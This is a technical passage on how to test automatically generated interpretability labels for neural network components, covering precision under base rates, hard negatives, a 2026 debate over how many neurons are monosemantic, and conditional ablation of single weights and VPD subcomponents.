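Detection needs little change. A component counts as firing on a passage if any token's causal importance passes the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, a judge who says yes to a passage whose highest importance is 0.09 would be marked wrong, though arguably right about the component. One could leave out passages whose highest importance is between, say, 0.01 and 0.1, and report how many there were.

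Fuzzing gains the most from using causal importance instead of activation as the target. The tester can put the wrong marks on tokens where the subcomponent has high activation but near-zero causal importance, such as the "is" in "the challenge is enormous". To reject those marks, a judge needs a label that states when the subcomponent matters, not just which inputs it responds to. Running the test again with activation as the target would show separately how well the label describes where the subcomponent is active. For 1.attn.q:308, the label "linking verbs" should score well when the target is activation but badly when it is causal importance.

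Even a perfect score would only mean that the label predicts the output of the network that estimates causal importance. If that network misestimates a subcomponent's importance, the label may reproduce the error.

### Base rates

A typical test set has about as many firing examples as non-firing ones, but firings are rare in ordinary text. This difference greatly affects precision, the share of the judge's yes answers that are correct.

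Suppose a component fires on 0.1% of tokens. A judge using the component's label correctly identifies 90% of those tokens (the recall) and wrongly predicts that it fires on 1% of the others (the false-alarm rate).

| | Balanced test | Natural text |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens where the component fires | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens where it doesn't | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Correct yes answers | 900 | 900 |
| False alarms | 10 | 9,990 |
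| Precision | 98.9% | 8.3% |

The label and the judge are the same in both columns. For a firing density *d*, recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, the precision is

*rd* / (*rd* + *f*(1 − *d*))

With the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision would be 91% for a component that fires on 10% of tokens, 48% at 1%, and 0.9% at 0.01%. Paulo and colleagues report that a given sparse autoencoder unit activates in less than 0.01% of contexts. The average live VPD subcomponent has an importance above zero on about 2.1% of tokens, which would give a precision of 66%, but a few subcomponents that fire on almost every token raise that average.

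Small tests will often miss this problem. To reach 50% precision in the example, the label would need a false-alarm rate of 0.09% instead of 1%. On a test with 50 non-firing tokens, a label with the 1% rate has a 61% chance of producing no false alarms, compared with 96% for a label with the 0.09% rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.09% takes about 3,300 random non-firing tokens with no false alarms.

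Some tests instead report the AUROC, the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen firing example higher than a randomly chosen non-firing one. This doesn't solve the problem, because the AUROC compares one example of each kind and so doesn't depend on how rare firings are.

To fix this, one can measure recall on a sample of firings and the false-alarm rate on a larger random sample of other tokens, then put both into the formula with the component's firing density. A judge then doesn't have to read a million tokens. If the label is a program, like those of Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, it can run on the whole text.

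How much precision a label needs depends on its use. The 8.3% precision in the example is still 83 times the base rate, which would help someone searching for components related to a topic, but it would not be enough for someone who wants to predict which texts an edit will affect. High precision can also be worthless when a component fires on most tokens. For the query subcomponent that fires on 96.7% of tokens, the label "every token" has 96.7% precision and perfect recall, so precision should be reported together with firing density.

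### Choosing hard negatives

Most random tokens are easy to reject, so random non-firing examples seldom reveal that a label is too broad. The alternative is to use hard negatives, which resemble the examples where the component fires but do not make it fire.

Return to the label "linking verbs" for 1.attn.q:308. In an invented sample of a million tokens, 20,000 are linking verbs, and the subcomponent fires on 1,000 of those and on nothing else. A judge who follows the label finds every firing and gives 19,000 false alarms, so the precision is 5%. The accuracy on a balanced test depends on the other half of the examples:

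| Non-firing examples | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 1.9% | 99% |
| Half random tokens, half linking verbs | 51% | 75% |
| Linking verbs only | 100% | 50% |

All three accuracies are correct for their own test sets, so scores from two studies are comparable only if both chose their negatives in the same way. Before using a false-alarm rate from hard negatives in the precision formula, one also has to weight it by the share of non-firing tokens that are hard negatives, which is 1.9% here.

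For VPD subcomponents, the most useful hard negatives are tokens with high activation and low importance, because a description of the input and a description of when the component matters give different predictions there. Passages on which a related subcomponent fires can also serve as hard negatives. Layer 1 has six value subcomponents whose labels all mean roughly "punctuation and syntax". Each label might score well against random negatives. If the negatives for one label were passages where any of the other five subcomponents fires and its own subcomponent does not, a judge could do little better than guess, because the labels don't describe any difference.

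Recall is hard to measure for components that rarely fire, because a test needs enough firings. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through Gemma 2 and a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 units per layer. In passages of 256 tokens, on average 30% of a layer's units fired no more than 200 times, and 15% never fired. With passages of 1,024 tokens, only 5% never fired. With 256-token passages of text closer to the autoencoder's training data, the share that never fired fell to 1%. A component that seems to fire too rarely to test may therefore only need longer passages or a different kind of text.

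### Good scores from random networks

A test of interpretability should give poor results for a network that has learned nothing, but common label scores often fail this check. Labels for the units of sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights can score about as well, on average, as those from trained transformers.

One possible explanation is that text has a lot of structure, which a random network largely preserves. A random transformer still gives the word "river" a similar vector each time it occurs, so a sparse autoencoder can find a unit that fires on "river". The label "the word river" is accurate and will score well in detection and fuzzing, although the network has learned nothing about rivers. Some units in trained transformers clearly reflect learned computation, but an average score doesn't show how many.

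In the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, annotators found patterns along random directions about as often as for neurons, so the 20% chance level is too low a baseline for a coherence test. A stronger baseline for VPD would be a decomposition of the same four-layer transformer before training, evaluated with the same intruder test and labelling prompt. If untrained subcomponents scored nearly as well, much of the coherence would come from the text. One could also compare each label with a rule that predicts firing from the current token alone. Even a correct label would struggle to beat this rule for a component that fires on commas. But if labels in later layers rarely beat it, there would be little evidence that they capture anything about context.

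Since a single score can conceal so much, *FADE* combines four:

- Clarity measures whether new text written to fit the label activates the unit.
- Responsiveness measures whether the unit is more active on natural text that fits the label than on text that doesn't.
- Purity measures whether the unit's strong activations occur only on text that fits the label.
- Faithfulness measures whether changing the unit's activation makes the model write more about the concept in the label.

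Together, these scores can help diagnose a bad label. With causal importance as the target, the label "linking verbs" would have high purity for 1.attn.q:308, because the subcomponent matters on almost nothing else, but low clarity and responsiveness, because it doesn't matter on most linking verbs. This pattern suggests that the label is too broad. A label that covered only "there is" would have good clarity and responsiveness but low purity, because the subcomponent also matters on verbs after "it" and "here".

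### How many neurons have "one main job"?

In October 2026, a public dispute about neurons showed how much a result can depend on the choice of standard. A neuron is one entry of the widened vector inside an MLP. Like a subcomponent, it can have one role when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, so researchers sometimes count the two signs, or poles, separately. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have "one main job", often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

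A 2023 OpenAI project, which Cammarata started, scored its labels by simulation and found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, objected that going from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like improvement. The figures come from different models, and the 1.7% refers to neurons while the 90% refers to poles.

A second count avoids comparing different models. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, the model studied in 2023, and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way. Because the network is the same, the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools and a different standard, but the available figures don't show how much is due to each. A neuron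 can have a recognisable main meaning even if no short label predicts its activation token by token, so at least part of the rise could occur without better predictions.

Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing. For example, one neuron's strong activations are about the *Titanic*, but its weaker ones include other voyages and steam engines, so lowering the threshold adds offshoots to what would otherwise be one narrow job. In smaller samples restricted to strong activations, Cammarata estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. Another neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as one job that grew by association, but someone grading labels could reasonably count two.

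Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought that Cammarata defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thought several of the examples still looked polysemantic, meaning that they had unrelated roles, and called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Hindustan Times also reports a concern that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, since the neuron could do something quite different in combination with others.

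The first objection is strong when a label only has to sound unified after the fact, because people with enough imagination can find a theme in almost any collection. But a unifying label can also be used to make predictions. In an old image model, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers long used it as an example of arbitrary mixing. Cammarata's new label for it is roughly "pointed shapes". If that label is right, the neuron should also respond to fox faces and pool tables but not to a snail's shell, and this is what happens. However, a snail's shell is a rather easy negative, and a pointed object to which the neuron does not respond would be more informative.

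*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, comes closest to a reply. It agrees that whether a neuron has one meaning can depend on what counts as a single concept, and that some neurons really are polysemantic. It therefore classifies a neuron's roles mainly by which other neurons drive it and which use its output. By this standard, most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have either a single role or one that matters far more than the rest.

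Tigges and colleagues also test their labels by prediction, which better answers the criticism that the labels are loose. A judge given a neuron's label can predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron will fire in a passage. The comparison is with random text, though, so the base-rate problem applies. If one passage in 100 contained a firing and the judge were equally accurate on passages with and without firings, only about 16% of the passages it picked would be correct. They also used the labels to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the labels capture something the neurons respond to, but it doesn't show that the neurons respond to nothing else.

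Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judged neurons by what they write and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A label based on the neuron's inputs would have to cover both subjects, while a label based on its output needs only the word "John". An existing automatic description of the neuron's inputs doesn't mention that word.

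Even a standard that needs no labels can give opposite impressions of which model is cleaner, depending on whether it is reported as a share of neurons or a number of neurons. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (leaving aside a set of neurons that is always on) raised its loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within the same limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the largest model needs a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest (21.5% against 37.9%) but about twenty times as many neurons per token, so explaining a single prediction involves far more of them.

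## Testing when a component matters by conditional ablation

The scores in the previous section compare a label with an estimate of where a component fires. Conditional ablation instead tests the label by removing the component everywhere except at the tokens that match the label and measuring how the model's predictions change.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim automated this test for single weights. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026), a newsletter from the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, describes an early stage of their project. In April, they were still setting weights to zero and reading passages where the predictions changed by different amounts. They wanted to find a regular expression or Python function that correctly predicts when a weight matters. In their July paper, a language model writes the function,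 and they score it by ablating the weight on held-out text.

They sampled nonzero weights from four models:

- The Gao model is a weight-sparse transformer for Python code, which OpenAI researchers introduced in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, so each neuron reads only a few entries of the residual stream.
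- The sparse Drori model learned from SimpleStories, a collection of simple English stories. It comes from *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), which doubts that circuits extracted from such models reflect their real computations.
- The dense Drori model has the same architecture and training text but no sparsity, which makes it the cleanest control.
- Pythia-70m is an ordinary dense model from EleutherAI, trained on The Pile.

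### The procedure for one weight

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the intact model and a copy with the weight set to zero over the same text, and record both cross-entropies.
2. At every token, compute the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. Keep the tokens with the largest values, enough of them to account for 90% of the total.
3. Show these tokens in context to a language model and ask for candidate rules, 100 by default. Each rule is a short Python function that can look at up to eight tokens on either side.
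4. For each rule, run the model twice more, once with the weight present only where the rule holds and once with it present only where the rule does not hold.
5. Score every rule and keep the best one.

The score depends on four losses: L_intact for the original model, L_ablated with the weight removed everywhere, L_rule with the weight restored where the rule holds, and L_elsewhere with it restored at all other tokens.

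recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L_intact) / (L_ablated − L_intact)

inverse = 1 − (L_elsewhere − L_intact) / (L_ablated − L_intact)

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Recovery is the share of the weight's effect on the loss that returns when the weight is present only at the rule's tokens. Inverse is the share that returns when the weight is present only at the other tokens, so a good rule has high recovery and low inverse. Coverage is the share of all tokens where the rule holds. The procedure rejects rules with coverage above 0.5, because a rule that holds almost everywhere would restore the weight almost everywhere. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule has a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25.

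Here is an invented example:

| Version of the model | Loss | Rise above intact |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2.34000 | 0 |
| Weight removed everywhere | 2.34040 | 0.00040 |
| Weight restored where the rule holds | 2.34005 | 0.00005 |
| Weight restored everywhere else | 2.34036 | 0.00036 |

Recovery is 1 − 0.00005/0.00040 = 0.875, and inverse is 1 − 0.00036/0.00040 = 0.10. The score is the smaller of recovery (0.875) and 1 − inverse (0.90), so it is 0.875. The weight passes if the rule holds on no more than half of the tokens.

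Differences this small are typical of single weights. Removing the Gao model's weight for "import" and "from" changes the loss by 0.00042, and its rule has a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%. Across the four models, the effects range from above 0.001 to below 0.000001, where numerical noise dominates the measurement. When a weight's effect is that small, its rule can score well by chance, because the score is a ratio of two tiny, noisy numbers. For example, one input weight of a neuron for double quotes has a perfect score of 1.00, but its effect is about the size of the noise.

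A rule that picks tokens at random serves as a baseline. If it picks 30% of tokens, it should restore about 30% of the effect and leave 70% to the other tokens, for a score of 0.3. A random rule's score is therefore about equal to its coverage, which is capped at 0.5, below the 0.75 needed to pass.

### How many weights pass

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report three rates for each model. The in-sample rate uses the text the language model used to write the rules, and the held-out rate uses new text. The robust rate also requires the held-out score to be confidently above that of an uninterpretable weight, so that a weight can't pass by chance on one sample.

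| | In-sample | Held-out | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao model (sparse) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Gao rate divided by Pythia rate | 3.1 | 7.1 | 38 |

The relative gap between the models grows as the measure gets stricter. However, even in the Gao model, fewer than half of the weights that pass under the held-out rate also pass under the robust rate. About a third of its weights count as interpretable by the held-out rate, and about a seventh by the robust rate.

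On held-out text, the two Drori models fall between the Gao model and Pythia-70m. The abstract of the ICML conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones. The Gao model's held-out rate is 35% and Pythia-70m's is 5%, so the sparse Drori model's should be 17% and the dense one's 9%. On the robust measure, both dense models drop to nearly zero, while the sparse models keep a sizeable share.

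The July paper's abstract gives another range for sparse models, 12 to 31%, without naming the measure. None of the Gao model's three rates is 31%, so this range can't be compared with any one column of the table.

All of these rates leave out weights that are exactly zero. The July paper's conclusion includes them and states that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have explanations. This is true but uninformative, because if 99% of a model's weights are zero, at least 99% of its parameters are "explained" even if nobody can interpret any of the nonzero ones.

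### Held-out text and the choice of labeller

The best of 100 rules will tend to look better than it is. Suppose the rules are equally good, but noise shifts each score independently, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score would then be about 0.25 above the true value, enough to lift a score of 0.5 to the threshold. The advantage disappears on new text because the noise is different. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim think dense models lose more on held-out text mainly because more of their weights start with scores near 0.5, which is about the highest a random rule can reach.

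To measure how much the choice of text matters, the researchers scored every weight again on ten separate slices of held-out text. Scores differ between weights partly because some weights are easier to describe than others, and partly because each weight's own score varies from slice to slice. Reliability is the share of the total variance that remains after subtracting this slice-to-slice variation:

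reliability = (total variance − slice-to-slice variance) / total variance

For example, if the total variance were 0.10 and the slice-to-slice variance were 0.053, the reliability would be 47%. Pythia-70m has this reliability, while the sparse models reach about 85 to 90%. So a weight's score in a sparse model depends mostly on the weight and its rule, but about half of the variation between Pythia's scores comes from the choice of text.

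A bad rule can score badly on every slice, so high reliability doesn't make a label correct. An interpretable weight can also have low reliability, because small effects are harder to measure and few weights in dense models have large ones. Pythia's robust rate of 0.4% is the share of weights that passed with the text available. Some of the others may have good labels that the test was too noisy to confirm, and more held-out text would reduce the noise and might raise the rate. Comparing the two Drori models avoids differences in architecture and training text, but not this difference in effect size.

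The share of weights that pass also depends on which language model writes the rules. The researchers repeated the evaluation with Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-4o as labellers, and stronger labellers found more passing weights. The share differed by up to about 30 percentage points, which is nearly as large as the Gao model's entire held-out rate. It also depends on the number of candidates, although on the sparse models it levels off at around 100. The four evaluated models ranked in the same order for every labeller, number of candidates and passing threshold the researchers tried, so the ranking is much better supported than any single percentage.

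### What the rules describe

Most rules check only the current token, for example whether it is a digit or one of the endings "ed", "ing", "s", "es" and "ly". Some also check a neighbour, such as whether the previous word ends in "ed". The median rule is four lines or fewer for every model, so longer rules can't explain why sparse models do better.

Each rule comes with a short phrase, which can be less accurate than the rule. For one Pythia-70m weight, the language model wrote "technical and structured delimiters", so a reader would expect the weight to matter mainly in code or formulas. The rule covers backslashes and opening braces, but also full stops, quotation marks and commas. One of the passages where the weight has a large effect is ordinary prose containing a comma. The rule itself passes, with a recovery of 79% and an inverse of 19%.

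In a few cases, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared a neuron with its individual input weights. One neuron in the Gao model fires mostly on numbers, so a label for the whole neuron would be something like "detects digits". It has only nine nonzero input weights, each with its own rule. Some rules match one-digit numbers, others match two-digit or three-digit numbers, and a few are more general. The single label for the neuron leaves out these differences. However, the paper marks weights with effects below 0.00001, and the rules for those weights deserve less trust.

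In another case, the result depended heavily on what the rules could express. Gao and colleagues had traced how their model closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quote, a second registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head in a later layer carries this information to the end of the string. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested a weight in this circuit that makes a closing quote less likely while the string is still open. When rules could check only the current token, the best score was −0.98, meaning that restoring the weight where the rule held made predictions worse than leaving it out. A researcher using only these rules would have judged the weight uninterpretable. The same quotation mark can open or close a string, so the token alone doesn't determine whether the weight will help. When rules could also check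 the previous eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83.

The most detailed case is a neuron in the sparse Drori model. It is most active on speech verbs such as "announced" and "whispered" and most negative on "is" and "are". It has 86 nonzero input weights. The researchers examined the 20 with the strongest effects, because the effects of the other 66 were below the noise floor. They sorted the 20 by their rules:

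| Where the weight matters | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Speech verbs, such as "said" and "shouted" | 6 |
| Mostly verbs of thought, such as "believed" | 3 |
| "Would" and "could" | 1 |
| Commas and full stops between clauses | 7 |
| Narrower patterns, such as the word "as" | 3 |

The weights for verbs of thought are negative, so they reduce the neuron's activation on words that might otherwise activate it as speech verbs do. The activation alone would not separate this suppression from the effects of other inputs, so here the labels on individual weights give information that a label on the neuron could not.

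The test doesn't support some of the sorting. The rule for "would" and "could" has a recovery of only 0.27 and an inverse of 0.73, so most of that weight's effect occurs where the rule doesn't apply. The researchers kept the description because it fits the roles of the neighbouring weights, but by their own criterion it is wrong or at least badly incomplete. They also suggest that the punctuation weights account for much of the neuron's negative activation on "is" and "are", since these verbs often come one or two tokens after a comma or full stop. But an MLP processes each position separately, so a weight's effect at a comma can't lower the same neuron's activation at a later "is". The explanation also requires the weight to lower the neuron's activation at the verb, and a rule about where removing the weight changes predictions doesn't establish that.

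### Why the inverse adds little

Recovery and inverse look like two independent checks. In practice, they are nearly the same one. Suppose that the weight's effects at different tokens simply add up. Let E be the total rise in loss when the weight is gone, made up of a part E_in from the rule's tokens and a part E_out from all the others. Restoring the weight at the rule's tokens removes E_in, and restoring it elsewhere removes E_out. Then

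recovery = E_in / E

inverse = E_out / E

recovery + inverse = 1

If the sum is 1, then 1 − inverse equals recovery, so the score is just the recovery, and a rule that passes one threshold automatically passes the other. The published examples come close to this:

| Rule | Model | Recovery | Inverse | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Import" or "from" | Gao | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Commas and other boundary tokens | Drori, dense | 0.96 | 0.10 | 1.06 |
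| Delimiters | Pythia-70m | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| The word "as" | Drori, sparse | 1.22 | −0.22 | 1.00 |
| "Would" or "could" | Drori, sparse | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

The inverse would matter if restoring a weight at different tokens could have the same effect. For example, a weight might write the same information at two tokens when later layers need only one copy. Restoring the weight at either token would then repair the predictions, so recovery and inverse would both be near 1. The high inverse would correctly show that restoring the weight also works at tokens outside the rule. None of the five examples shows this pattern.

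Because the score is close to the recovery alone, it hardly penalises a rule for being too broad. Suppose a weight matters only on "import" and "from", which make up 1% of the text. A rule for those two words has a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. So does a rule that holds on every lower-case word, even if it covers 40% of the text, because restoring a weight where it has no effect changes nothing. Both rules score 1, and only the coverage limit of 0.5 excludes even broader rules. The detection scores in the previous section would instead penalise the broad rule for every unnecessary token.

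Publishing the coverage next to each score would help, since a recovery of 0.8 is much more impressive at 1% coverage than at 45%. One could also correct for chance with (recovery − coverage) / (1 − coverage), which is 0 for a random rule and 1 for a perfect one. For a recovery of 0.8, this gives 0.80 at 1% coverage and 0.64 at 45%. But a needlessly broad rule that recovers everything would still score 1, so the best check is to test parts of the rule separately. If restoring the weight only on the lower-case words other than "import" and "from" recovers nothing, those words can be dropped from the rule.

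### Effects that cancel

The procedure selects tokens by KL divergence but scores rules by cross-entropy, and the two measures can give different results. KL divergence is never negative, so every change in the predictions adds to the total. Ablating a weight raises cross-entropy where the weight helps and lowers it where the weight hurts, so effects at different tokens can cancel.

Suppose that a weight lowers the total loss on digits by 10 units and raises it on commas by 8, for a net benefit of 2. The total KL divergence is 10 on digits and 8 on commas. If effects add up, two possible rules would have these scores:

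| Rule | Recovery by loss | Inverse by loss | Score by loss | Recovery by KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10/2 = 5 | −8/2 = −4 | 5 | 10/18 = 0.56 |
| Digits and commas | 2/2 = 1 | 0 | 1 | 18/18 = 1 |

The procedure would choose "digits", although the weight changes predictions almost as much on commas. Scoring by KL divergence instead would reverse the order, and "digits" would fail. KL divergence would also better fit the paper's definition, under which a weight matters wherever removing it changes the model's predictions, whether or not they get worse. If the benefit and harm were almost equal, the loss-based score would be very unstable because its denominator, the net effect, would be close to zero.

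The weight for "as" is a mild real example. Its recovery is 1.22 and its inverse is −0.22, so at other tokens it has an opposite effect on the loss that is 22% as large as its net effect. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim take negative inverses as evidence that a rule has found a real, localised effect. That is reasonable, but a recovery above 1 is also a sign that the weight does something elsewhere that the label leaves out.

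Work on another kind of weight suggests that mixed effects are common. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) rewrites a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million virtual weights, each a direct connection between two interpretable units, such as an input token and a predicted token. It measures a virtual weight's effectiveness (its estimated effect on the predictions, measured by KL divergence) separately from its helpfulness (the average change in loss when it is removed). A single virtual weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so Turner and colleagues needed a lot of text to establish even whether it helps or hurts on average. They used a billion tokens for a random sample of weights.

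They also found that the most effective virtual weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while those of moderate effectiveness were a mix of helpful and harmful. If the single weights in the Gao and Drori models behave similarly, cancellation should be a minor problem for the weights with the largest effects and a more serious one for the rest. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because virtual weights are products of several matrices, and removing one doesn't correspond to setting any single parameter to zero.

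### What a passing rule leaves open

The researchers describe their rates as a lower bound, because their rules can't express many reasonable conditions. A rule with eight tokens of context on either side can't reliably detect whether a text is inside a long string, and can't check at all whether a phrase refers to a person. A weight that depends on such conditions counts as uninterpretable even if a person could describe it easily. The large differences between language models also suggest that some weights fail only because nobody proposed the right rule. But the test also accepts rules that are much too broad, so the rates are not a lower bound on the share of weights with accurate labels.

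The held-out text comes from the same distribution as the text that produced the rules. For the Gao model, that distribution only approximates the training data, which OpenAI didn't release, so the researchers used CodeParrot, a public collection of Python code. The model's loss is 2.34 on CodeParrot, 3.70 on SimpleStories and 4.50 on French Wikipedia. This confirms that CodeParrot is much closer to the training data than English stories are, but not that it is a close match. When Lin and colleagues labelled the same model's neurons, they found that comments, strings and variable names in public Python code often contained words the model had not learned. This made the strongest examples hard to interpret, so they simplified the code before labelling. A rule that passes on CodeParrot could therefore describe how the weight behaves on unfamiliar text, and might do worse on the model's training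 data.

A passing rule also does not specify what the weight computes, so two weights that promote quite different next tokens could share a rule and both score 1.

### Applying the test to rank-one subcomponents

The same test would work on the subcomponents that VPD finds. During VPD's training, Bushnaq and colleagues already use a separate multiplier, or mask, for each subcomponent at each token. For a label test, the label would set the mask. At token *t*, one would replace the weight matrix W with

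W − (1 − m_t) U Vᵀ

where m_t is 1 if the label applies at that token and 0 if it doesn't. The rest of the model stays intact. With one label per subcomponent, the test takes three runs over the text in addition to a single intact run that all subcomponents share. For the 9,972 live subcomponents, that makes about 30,000 runs of a small model.

Testing a label written as a phrase would require deciding at every token whether the label applies. For 10,000 labels and 100,000 tokens of text, that is a billion decisions, far too many for a language model to make separately. Labels written as programs avoid this problem. For other labels, a judge could read the tokens with the largest effects, along with a random sample of the rest to estimate coverage. As long as effects roughly add up, this would give a good estimate of the recovery.

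With VPD, unlike with single weights, one can also run the test using causal importance in place of the label, restoring the subcomponent wherever its importance exceeds 0.1. If this recovers 95% of the effect and the label recovers 50%, the label is missing important cases. If importance also recovers only 50%, the network that estimates it is inaccurate for this subcomponent, and a label based on those estimates is unlikely to do better.

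Not penalizing breadth would be a serious problem here. The subcomponent from the earlier example, 1.attn.q:308, matters on linking verbs after "it", "there" or "here". The previous section's invented sample of a million tokens contained 20,000 linking verbs, and the subcomponent fired on 1,000 of them.

| Where the subcomponent is present | Coverage | Expected recovery |
|---|---|---|
| All linking verbs | 2% | About 1 |
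| Linking verbs after "it", "there" or "here" | 0.1% | About 1 |
| All other linking verbs | 1.9% | About 0 |

The label "linking verbs" would pass easily, although it is wrong about 95% of the tokens it covers. VPD's training makes this likely, because it requires an unimportant subcomponent to be harmless whether present or absent. Restoring one at extra tokens should therefore do no harm. The mistake shows up only in the last row, so a useful test for subcomponents would have to include comparisons between a label and a narrower version of it.

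Key and value subcomponents raise a different difficulty, because they can be used at one token and change predictions at another. The procedure shows the labeller the tokens where predictions change, but restores the component at the tokens where the labeller's rule holds. For example, the key subcomponent 1.attn.k:485 is used at "there", but its effect appears later, when the model attends back from "is". A labeller who saw only the tokens with changed predictions would probably write a rule about verbs. Restoring the subcomponent at the verbs would then recover almost nothing, because the relevant key is at "there". The same problem could affect single weights in key and value matrices, and might make some of them look uninterpretable. For VPD subcomponents, choosing the examples by causal importance avoids the problem, since causal importance refers to the token where the subcomponent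 is used.

One could also test all the labels together by using them to choose which subcomponents to keep at each token. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the subcomponents with an importance above 0.1 at each token, the model's loss was 2.95. Comparing the two losses would show how much predictive performance is lost by replacing importance values with labels. The loss with labels would probably be much higher than 2.95, since about 200 subcomponents are in use at a typical token and a few wrong labels could remove essential ones and ruin the prediction.

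No published study appears to have run either version of this test on rank-one subcomponents, but a few experiments come close. Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, a report shared by Goodfire, tested groups of subcomponents in the 67-million-parameter model. On the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", removing the selected groups lowered the log-probability of "her" by 14.24. Starting with every subcomponent off and switching on only those groups restored 99.9% of the difference between the all-off and all-on models. The 99.9% is also a recovery score, but it measures whether a set of subcomponents is enough for one prediction, and no label determines where they are switched on.

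In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey choose a kind of input, such as CSS (the language that sets the style of web pages), and decompose only the parts of the model that process it. They put everything else into one large catch-all component. Their method finds the components that matter on the chosen inputs, whereas testing a label means starting with a component and checking whether the label correctly identifies the inputs on which that component matters.

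The closest thing to a test of a subcomponent's label is a Goodfire hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, which aimed to make the 67-million-parameter model bad at German without harming its English. Of 16 subcomponents related to German, only one had a label that mentioned German and no other language. Rescaling that subcomponent alone, with its sign reversed, raised the loss on German to the level of random guessing. French and Spanish were almost unaffected, as expected from the label, but performance on Italian got worse. The subcomponent's examples, inspected afterwards, indicated that it was not purely German. Conditional ablation could have caught this before the edit. If the subcomponent had been ablated on all text except German, any rise in the loss on Italian would have been evidence against the label.

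## Testing what a component does by removing or editing it

Two components can matter on exactly the same tokens but have opposite effects on the next-token prediction, so conditional ablation can't test a claim about what a component does. To test such a claim, researchers delete or alter the component and check whether the model's predictions change as the claim implies. They need to write down the expected change first, because the 67-million-parameter model chooses among about 50,000 possible next tokens, and deleting almost any component will shift the probabilities of some of them in a way that seems to fit the component's label.

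### From a label to a prediction

A testable prediction specifies which outputs should change, in what direction and on which inputs, as well as something that should stay the same.

The key subcomponent 1.attn.k:485 has the automatic label "predicts existence or copula verbs after 'there' / 'it'". If the label is right, deleting the subcomponent at "there" should make "is", "are" and "was" less likely as the next token, and should not change the probability of "is" after "she". If the subcomponent only affects attention from the verb back to "there", as the analysis by Bushnaq and colleagues suggests, deleting it should instead change the predictions after "is". Testing this on a few hundred passages containing "there is" could show which account is right, but nobody seems to have published the result.

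According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, deleting a unit (ablation) suggests that it is necessary for a behaviour on the texts tested, while adding the unit's direction to the model's activations (steering) suggests that it is sufficient in a particular context. If a component raises the probability of ">", deleting it should make ">" less likely where the model would have predicted it, and strengthening it should make ">" more likely where the model was uncertain.

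### Controls

Any large enough deletion damages predictions, so the first control is to delete something else of the same size. For a rank-one subcomponent, the natural measure of size is the absolute value of its activation, which is the length of the vector that deletion removes. A fair control is therefore to delete another subcomponent of the same matrix with a similar absolute activation at the same token, or to subtract a random vector of the same length. If the control weakens the prediction of ">" just as much, the effect of the original deletion is no evidence for a label about brackets.

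The second control is to test the component on inputs its label doesn't cover. Deleting 3.attn.o:806 ruins the prediction of ">" in one of the team's examples, so a researcher who tried only bracket prompts might label it a bracket component. It seems mainly to set the typical size of activations, and deleting it on ordinary prose should quickly show that the bracket label is wrong.

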